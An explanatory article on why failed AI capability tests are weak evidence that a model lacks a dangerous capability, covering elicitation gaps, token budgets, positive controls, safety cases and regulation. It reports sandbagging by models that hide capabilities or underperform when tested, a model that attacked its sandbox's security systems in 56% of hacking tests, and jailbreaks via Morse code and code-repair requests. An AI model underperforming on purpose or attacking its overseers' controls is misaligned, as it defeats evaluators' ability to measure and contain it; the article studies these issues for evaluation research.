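All of these bounds apply only to the setup that produced the failures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If Claude Mythos Preview had failed 520 out of 520 attempts with 10 million tokens each, testers could have been 95% confident that its success rate at that budget was below 0.57%. With 100 million tokens per attempt, it actually succeeded in 3 of 10.

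The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what better elicitation would get from it. Researchers can't measure the whole gap because they don't know the best possible setup, but they can compare setups they have tried.

#### Changes of scaffold

In the best-known case, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first solved only 5% of the tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold built by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, the same model solved 71% of the tests on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, according to Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Project Zero researchers, also raised the top score on a harder group of memory-corruption tests from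 24% to 76%. They still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on security work.

Repeating the original test would only have made the estimate of about 5% more precise. A reader who took that figure as the limit of GPT-4 Turbo's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

Other comparisons found much smaller gaps. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the model succeeded on about 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 release succeeded on about 30%. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that rated possible actions, which raised the score to 38%, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so it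 is also easy to make a model perform worse by accident.

METR took this as tentative evidence that a competently trained model is hard to improve dramatically, although it expected that substantial further improvement was possible. METR noted that it had chosen the tasks partly for their suitable difficulty, which could exaggerate the gains. It also noted that the gains could have been larger if it had been able to fine-tune the model freely, or if it had tested dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less to optimise the model.

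METR (2026) found no clear difference in measured time horizons between its own general-purpose scaffolds and Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about even, and Codex did so in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. While checking the failures, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them. A scoring bug like this can produce a null result even when the model has done the task.

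*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction, made before the study, that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained the most from a more structured scaffold on the harder tasks.

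The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the tools may explain some of the difference. Starace cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

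In contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that uses many tokens could therefore fail far more often under a tight token limit, even if it did nearly as well under a generous one.

How much a better setup raises a model's score seems to depend mostly on how good the first setup was. Two well-developed scaffolds tend to give similar scores, while a poor one can miss most of what a model can do. But even a small gain matters for a claim of absence, because the rates in question are close to zero. A gain of 8 points would make little difference to a model that already succeeds 60% of the time, but it would put a model that scores zero on a hazardous task above the 5% floor.

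#### Changes of budget

Errors caused by too small a computing budget are easier to find, because testers can raise the budget and see whether the results change. On about 8% of AISI's short security tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks required up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

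A fixed token budget causes models to fail the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Long tasks also matter most for claims about serious attacks, so a capped test is least informative on the tasks where a null result would be most reassuring.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the study behind many of these figures, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It used only simple methods: larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work when a run became too long, and repeated submissions. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a test at a fixed budget may understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last. Earlier work by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported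 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also concluded that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

Results also depended on whether the model was told if each submission was correct. This feedback helped most on a set of expert-level questions and a set of real programming problems. Testers who want to know what an attacker could achieve should probably provide it for tasks such as breaking into a system, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked.

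More compute doesn't always improve performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A score that has levelled off as compute increases is better evidence of a limit than one still rising, although a different scaffold might raise it.

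### Failures by models that are already out of date

A null result can mislead readers even more when they apply it to a different model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

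These papers often describe their results more broadly than the tests allow. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts include whether the researchers turned reasoning on. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may not realise the researchers tested a small, cheap model with no tools.

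The median lag is less certain than it looks, because few papers give their test dates and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller because more careful researchers wrote those papers, or because the estimated dates exaggerate the lag.

Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know which conclusions would change with a newer model. A paper may have found a weakness that the best models still have. The audit is a reason to check which model and settings produced a failure before citing it as evidence of what AI can't do.

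### Can testing ever give an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. They take a completed task as conclusive proof that the model can do at least that much. When a model fails, they say, testers have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its best performance. More fine-tuning or a new scaffold might produce a success, and a model with most of the skills for a task might even pick up the missing one from information in its prompt.

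They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These arguments often assume that a model which did not show a dangerous capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart think developers shouldn't rely on tests as their main assurance of safety.

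Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle, for the misuse of existing models. Here testers only need to find everything an attacker could make a model do, not everything it could ever do. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it on hazardous tasks. They lose these advantages if the model's weights (the trained parameters) are public or stolen, because attackers can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important ways to misuse models or failed to elicit their full abilities.

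The exception doesn't cover a system that pursues harmful goals on its own. Such a system might use abilities that human testers failed to bring out, so testers would need to do more than outperform human attackers.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failed attempts can prove a model lacks a capability under every possible setup, just as, in Popper's example, no search can prove that there are no white ravens. They also argue that such failures aren't strong evidence of absence, but they support this mainly with examples of large elicitation gaps. GPT-4 Turbo's first score came from a poor setup, and METR's 2026 comparison suggests that a mature setup for software tasks may leave much less undiscovered. How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on how often the procedure would find the capability if it were there, which testers can estimate for some procedures.

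Results have also been mixed for their very uncertain prediction that future models might depend less on scaffolding and so become easier to elicit. Starace found the opposite within one family of models, and in AISI's tests, newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones did.

### When is a clean sheet strong evidence?

Kaur thinks that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far, and works out when a test with no harmful outputs (a clean sheet) should change a reader's mind. The method compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output. Under the risky hypothesis, it does so at rate p. Under the safer one the rate is lower, and Kaur usually assumes it is half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet over n prompts is then

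[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio below 1 favours the safer hypothesis. The table gives the result for 520 prompts, assuming even odds between the two hypotheses before the test. The last two columns show the probability of the risky hypothesis after the test.

| Harm rate if risky | Harmful outputs expected in 520 (risky, safer) | Likelihood ratio of a clean sheet | After a clean sheet | After one harmful output |
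|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2, 2.6 | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.59 | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.77 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.97 | 49% | 66% |

If the risky rate is 1%, about five of 520 outputs should be harmful, so finding none is surprising and informative. If it is 0.01%, a test of this size will nearly always produce no harmful outputs under either hypothesis.

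#### The rate below which no benchmark is large enough

To reduce the odds of the risky hypothesis tenfold when its harm rate is 1%, testers need 458 clean prompts. AdvBench is big enough for that. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds. That regulator should want the odds reduced a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. (Kaur gives figures one lower in each case, because the preprint rounds down where it should round up.)

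The benchmark eventually becomes too large to build. If 100,000 independent prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, and requiring a tenfold reduction raises the boundary to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates. For any that are, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

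The largest benchmark that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none on AdvBench 59% of the time.

#### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also calculates the harm rate at which a clean sheet and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence. When the safer rate is half the risky one, this "crossing rate" is approximately ln 2 ÷ n, or about 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below it, one harmful output shifts the odds more than a clean sheet does, and above it, less.

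The formula is correct, but Kaur's main illustration is easy to misread. The preprint reports that, with 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, seeing no harmful outputs carries 1.4 times the evidence of seeing one. But at that rate, both results favour the safer hypothesis. A reader who expected five harmful outputs and saw one should become less worried, though not by as much as a reader who saw none. The two results point in opposite directions only when the risky rate is below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. So with 520 prompts, seeing none should reduce worry more than seeing one increases it only when the risky rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

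This comparison concerns how often a model misbehaves, so it doesn't weaken the force of a single verified success for an existence claim.

#### Common behaviours and rare capabilities

Kaur's preprint treats existence claims separately. If a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, the preprint assigns a likelihood ratio of 1/ε to a reproduced success and about 1 to a null result, "whatever n is". Both statements need a qualification. The first assumes that the procedure always finds a capability that is present. If it finds the capability only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.3/ε.

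A capable model is likely to fail all n attempts only if its successes are so rare that testers would expect far fewer than one in n attempts, or if the setup can't bring out the capability at all. Suppose a capable model succeeds in 1% of attempts under the tested setup and an incapable one never does. The chance that a capable model fails 520 times in a row is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, so 520 failures are about 186 times more probable if the model is incapable. That is strong evidence that it is. If a capable model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, it will fail all 520 about 99.5% of the time, and the null result is almost no evidence that the model is incapable.

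Never seeing a behavior in testing can be convincing evidence that a chatbot is rarely rude, but not that it can't help design weapons. If a chatbot insults one user in 100, it will probably do so several times in 520 ordinary conversations, without any skilled prompting. A capability for a hazardous task may appear only with the right tools, enough time and a well-chosen prompt. In that case, a model with the capability and a model without it will both fail every time if the test provides none of these.

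Even for a common behaviour, the prompts must resemble the situations that matter. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what determined attackers send.

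### How sensitive was the test?

The sensitivity of a test procedure is the probability that it reveals a capability that is present. It depends on both luck and elicitation. Suppose a procedure never reports a false success, and that 100 of the 200 models tested have the capability. With 90% sensitivity, the procedure finds the capability in 90 of those 100 models and misses it in 10. The 100 models without the capability also produce null results, so 10 of the 110 models with null results, or 9%, have the capability. With 30% sensitivity, the procedure misses it in 70 models, so 70 of the 170 models with null results, or 41%, have it.

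For a prior probability π and sensitivity s, the probability that the model has the capability after a null result is

π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

| Sensitivity | After a null result, if the prior was 10% | If it was 50% | If it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

A failure on a test with 30% sensitivity is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. If people already had good reason to think the model could do the task, for example because a slightly weaker model can, then even a failure on a test with 90% sensitivity leaves the answer largely uncertain.

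The table also shows why successes usually carry more weight than failures. A success from a test with perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. For a null result to shift the odds equally far the other way, the test could miss only one capable model in 1,000. Careful checking can make false successes very rare, but it's much harder to be sure that elicitation works on 99.9% of capable models.

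#### Why more attempts stop helping

Separating luck from elicitation shows how far repetition can raise sensitivity. Let c be the probability that the chosen setup can bring out the capability at all, if the model has it, and let p be the success rate when it can. After n attempts, sensitivity is

s = c × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a test setup has a 70% chance (c) of being able to elicit a capability that the model has, and each attempt with a setup that can elicit it has a 10% chance (p) of succeeding. Ten attempts then have a sensitivity of 46%, meaning a 46% chance of detecting the capability if the model has it. If testers start from even odds, ten failures leave a 35% probability that the model has the capability. Fifty failures lower this to 23%. A thousand failures also leave it at 23%, because repeating the same setup cannot raise sensitivity above 70%. After 50 failures, testers would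 learn more from a new scaffold or a larger budget than from further attempts.

The value of c is usually a judgement, but stating one is better than reporting 1,000 failures with an upper bound of 0.3%, which readers may take as a limit on what the model can do.

#### Positive controls

Testers can estimate sensitivity with a positive control, a model known to have the capability that they run through the same test. Claude Mythos Preview can now serve as one for The Last Ones, because it has already completed the attack on that network. Suppose another team builds its own setup for the network, tests a new model and records no successes. If Mythos Preview also fails every time in that setup, the null result is very weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. A team with a limit of 10 million tokens would probably soon see Mythos Preview fail too.

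Testers should still be cautious when the control succeeds, because Mythos Preview may complete the attack easily in a setup where a weaker model would succeed only once in 50 attempts. The best control is a model that can only just do the task, and several controls are better than one. If testers find the capability in 9 of 10 controls, the 95% interval for the procedure's sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Suppose they start with even odds that a new model has the capability, and the procedure doesn't find it. The probability that the model has it is then 31% if the sensitivity is 55%, compared with 9% if it is the measured 90%.

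Controls can also show which elicitation methods work. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested methods on 11 small and medium-sized models that training had "locked", so that they gave poor answers to questions they were able to answer. Because the researchers knew what the models could do, they could measure how much each method recovered. Their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activity, restored 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. A simpler method of the same kind often failed. A tester who used only that method would have recorded null results for some models that had the capability.

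The internal pattern that Le and colleagues had to adjust depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the poor answers. A method that works on controls made in one way may therefore be less sensitive to a capability hidden for another reason. Models may also underperform when they detect a test, which would make the method's real sensitivity lower than its sensitivity on controls.

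The false-positive rate also matters for null results. Kaur's formula for the likelihood ratio of one null result is (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀), where q₁ is the chance of a reported success if the claim is true and q₀ is the chance if it is false. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one null result cuts the odds that the claim is true ninefold. If q₀ is 85%, it cuts them by only a third, because the procedure reports success for nearly every model and a rare failure is mostly chance. Benchmarks that publish only how often an attack succeeds omit the false-positive rate, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

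Kaur reports that AI developers routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in those models. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Without those counts, outsiders can't calculate even the simple upper bound for the developer's setup.

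## Can the absence of a capability be established with high certainty?

In medicine, GRADE reviewers can be highly certain that a treatment has "little or no effect" when the whole confidence interval lies in a trivial range and the trials have no other serious problems, as with corticosteroids and gastrointestinal bleeding.

A capability test can easily produce a narrow confidence interval. If a model fails all 3,000 attempts at a simulated network attack under one setup, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.1%, and a reviewer has no reason to rate down for imprecision. High certainty is the right rating for the claim that the model fails under that setup.

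The evidence for the claim that no setup would work is indirect in GRADE's terms, because the tested setup is a substitute for the prompts, tools and budgets that an attacker would use. Patients in a trial usually resemble other patients closely enough that indirectness lowers the rating by one level, but a new scaffold can change a model's results completely, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Rating down two levels, to low, therefore seems fair for a claim about every possible setup.

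AI safety researchers broadly agree that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour" (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). In one of the report's examples, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code.

### Putting limits on the claim

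An absence claim is easier to support if it covers fewer setups. "The model can't take over a company network" covers every setup. A narrower claim might be that nobody without security training, spending up to $5,000 through the developer's public interface and using methods published by the test date, can get the model to take over a small company network in more than 5% of attempts. Testers can search those setups reasonably well, and one verified demonstration of a higher success rate within those limits would refute the claim.

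The limit on access probably makes the most difference. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that anyone who has a model's weights can easily fine-tune its safeguards away. A finding of absence that holds for customers of a paid service may therefore no longer hold if someone steals the weights.

The limits should also cover tools, because a scaffold can do much of the task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that combined a very small language model with pattern-matching code and a hand-written collection of exploits. The pipeline found all nine weaknesses planted in a program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. A claim that the model can't find such flaws would be true of the model alone, but an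 attacker would use the pipeline.

Absence is much easier to support when the model falls well short of the task. If it can't do something far simpler than the hazardous task, even much better elicitation is unlikely to make it capable of the hazardous one. *Safety Cases* (2024) advises developers to demonstrate "a comfortable margin of safety", and rates arguments from capability tests as potentially strong but hard to extend to more powerful systems. In a call for research proposals, the foundation Open Philanthropy cites a similar argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks that a model that fails today's tests is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Successes are usually stronger evidence than failures, but here the reverse is true because the tests he has in mind are much easier than causing the harms they stand for. The argument no longer helps once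 a model passes the easy tests, as leading models increasingly do.

### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. This is an "inability" argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

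The broad claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Attacks are divided into familiar and novel kinds, and the developer runs capability tests only for the familiar ones. Nobody can list the novel kinds in advance, so the developer monitors the model after release and keeps a plan for taking it offline.

The developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps a technically literate non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer examines at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This reasoning assumes that people and models find the same things difficult. That assumption is shaky, because Claude Mythos Preview took over one simulated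 network but got stuck in the office-computing parts of another.

Testers can't attack a real power station, so they next choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They would set the pass mark by measuring how well apprentices and non-experts do with only an internet search. The argument then depends on uplift as well as capability, and baselines are hard to guess, as Hong and colleagues found in their biology trial.

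The developer then runs the tests and has to show that a poor score reflects the system's limits rather than low-effort elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the threat is unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated attackers, they say testers should keep revising the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement.

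Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which the argument could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to pick tasks that their model does badly on. People who find better scaffolds may keep them secret. Government hackers may have a private collection of software flaws and could use it to fine-tune the model in ways that testers can't copy. Their main remedy for hidden improvements is to set the capability threshold conservatively, which amounts to requiring a wide margin.

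The template treats every claim as simply true, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. Suppose the argument needs seven claims to hold:

- the risk models cover the important attacks
- the proxy tasks represent those attacks
- the pass mark is right
- the test setups suit the risk models
- the testers ran the tests without serious errors
- they elicited the model well enough
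- the model did not sandbag

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the seven claims and the errors are independent, the probability that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The model might lack the capability even if one of the claims is wrong, so 70% is a minimum for the probability that it lacks the capability. To raise that minimum to 95%, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each claim.

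### When can testers stop?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the target of elicitation as the score a model would reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Another developer's framework sets much the same target, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The reviewers gave that framework's justification 75% and wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing the testers used for fine-tuning. Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether the testers' effort was comparable to an attacker's.

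The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. It discusses having them put in more effort than an attacker would, but says this is probably too conservative and leaves open the question of when to stop.

Stopping when improvements become small, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, has a related problem. The improvements may have become small only because the testers ran out of ideas. If 5% of all plausible changes to the setup would bring out the capability, testers who tried 20 changes would miss it about 36% of the time. Attackers who between them tried 100 changes would have a 99.4% chance of finding one that works. These figures treat the changes as random draws, whereas good testers try the most promising ones first, so their real chance of missing the capability is probably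 somewhat lower.

A bounded claim can partly survive the objection, because testers only have to cover what one kind of attacker could do, rather than finish the search. A novice with $5,000 won't build 100 good scaffolds, but may be able to download one that a skilled person has published. An attacker's own skill and budget are therefore a poor guide to the methods the attacker can use. This is why the claim's date limit matters. The claim should cover the methods an attacker could obtain by that date, including other people's.

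### What would high certainty take?

Testers can use positive controls to estimate a procedure's sensitivity, but they need many of them. If a procedure detects ten out of ten controls, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 74%. A procedure with a true sensitivity of 74% would detect all ten about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

In general, n detections in n controls support a sensitivity of at least 0.05^(1/n). The table applies this lower bound to a model that then produces a null result, assuming that the procedure never reports a false success.

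| Controls detected | Sensitivity is at least | Chance the model has the capability, if the prior was 10% | If the prior was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 3% | 21% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

A sensitivity of 95% is a reasonable minimum for an absence claim that people will rely on. Demonstrating that sensitivity takes 59 detections in 59 controls, or 92 in 93 if there is a single miss.

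Nobody has 59 separate models that can take over a simulated company network. Running Mythos Preview 59 times would show only how reliably the procedure works on that one model. Testers could make controls by training capable models to hide what they can do, but the procedure would tend to give the same result on controls made from the same model. If testers made ten from each of six models, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the 60 controls would provide about as much evidence as 16 independent ones. Detecting the hidden capability in all 60 would support a sensitivity of about 83%.

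Controls cover only capabilities that somebody has already elicited, so they leave out those that are harder to elicit, and the measured sensitivity is probably too high. A task that no model has ever done has no controls at all. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower simulation in April 2026, testers had no model that they knew could finish it.

High certainty is therefore realistic for a bounded claim about an ordinary model and a capability that many other models have. A regulator could reach it when checking whether a small public model still lags well behind the leading models. For the most capable new model and a hazard that no earlier model posed, moderate certainty is probably the most anyone could justify today.

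### Decisions made without proof of absence

Developers usually have to decide how to handle a new model long before they could gather this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

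On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

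"Cannot rule out" is a statement about certainty. OpenAI had not shown that the model had the capability, but it no longer trusted the evidence that the capability was absent, so it acted much as if it were present. This seems sensible when a needless precaution wastes weeks and a missed hazard could do far more harm.

OpenAI took 25 days to settle the question. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in its training data. It then built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer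 underneath.

A demonstration can settle these existence claims, because a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw can't have come from the training data. Applying the word "many" in the definition still required judgement, since the examples OpenAI described involve browser software and one operating system. Two days later OpenAI released the model widely, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

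*Path to Astra* also reports a null result with a working control, though for propensity rather than capability. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Because the test detected the behaviour in the older model, Astra's result is stronger evidence than it would be alone. But the test covers only one kind of temptation, and a model that recognised the trap would also have refrained.

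#### A finding that rests on an earlier finding

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic can treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities without proving that it has them, but its conclusion about CB-2 is a finding of absence.

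Anthropic based the second judgement mainly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified it. Observed weaknesses are better evidence than a null result alone, because they give a reason to expect failure. But the finding about Opus 5.5 can be no more certain than the earlier finding about Mythos 5.1, and a good scaffold or a competent human partner might make up for some of the weaknesses.

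In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi noticed the same pattern with an earlier model, which Anthropic also judged not to have crossed the higher thresholds because it resembled a model that had not. He accepted the reasoning but complained that models now pass all the autonomy tests, so the company has to rely on its impressions.

Anthropic limits the damage that a mistake would do by applying the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. On cyber, the system card reports "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This wording is careful, but readers would also need to know how often the tests would detect such a capability if it were present.

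#### What regulators do

A government can also act on a single counterexample. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own testers judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The testers had not shown, and could not have shown, that no other jailbreak existed.

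The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led, covers how developers search for dangerous capabilities. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. The methods listed include more computing power, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

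The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's obligations for the riskiest models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies may also comply in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and restrict its availability.

This requires a thorough search but doesn't settle when to stop. "State of the art" and "match the misuser" can also require different amounts of work. State-of-the-art methods are more than the threat requires when the misuser is a novice, but the public ones may fall short of what a government's hackers have.

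The institute found that for some chemical and biological tasks, developers reported whether a model succeeded at least once in five attempts. A model with a 5% success rate on a task would fail all five attempts about 77% of the time, so this measure would usually miss the capability.

### How other fields grade absence

Particle physicists routinely publish claims of absence with stated limits. In 2003, experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, excluded a standard Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV (a unit of mass) at 95% confidence. This did not rule out a heavier one, and CERN found the particle at about 125 GeV in 2012.

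Physicists also avoid excluding a particle based on an experiment that could hardly have detected it. Suppose a detector should record three events on average from ordinary processes, and a new particle would add only half an event. The chance of recording none is 3% if the particle exists and 5% if it doesn't, so recording none is weak evidence against the particle, even though 3% is low. Physicists divide the first probability by the second and usually exclude the particle only if the ratio is below 5%. Here it is 61%, so they don't exclude it. For a null result this ratio is the likelihood ratio, so a capability test with no false successes would need more than 95% sensitivity to meet the same standard. Physicists can calculate from theory how many events a particle would produce, but nobody has a theory of how often a capable model should succeed with a given scaffold.

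Veterinary authorities have to show that a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. They choose a minimum prevalence, say 1%, and test enough animals to be 95% sure of finding at least one case if the disease is that common. This takes 299 randomly chosen animals with a perfect test, and 332 with a test that catches 90% of infected animals. Such a survey can miss a disease that affects one animal in 10,000, but a contagious disease seldom stays that rare for long. AI testers can't rely on this, because a capability that appears under one setup in 10,000 doesn't spread to the others.

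Disease-free status is also temporary. Countries with this status for foot-and-mouth disease have to reconfirm it every year, and a single outbreak suspends it. Germany had not had a case since 1988, but it lost its status immediately when the virus appeared in a herd of water buffalo near Berlin in January 2025.

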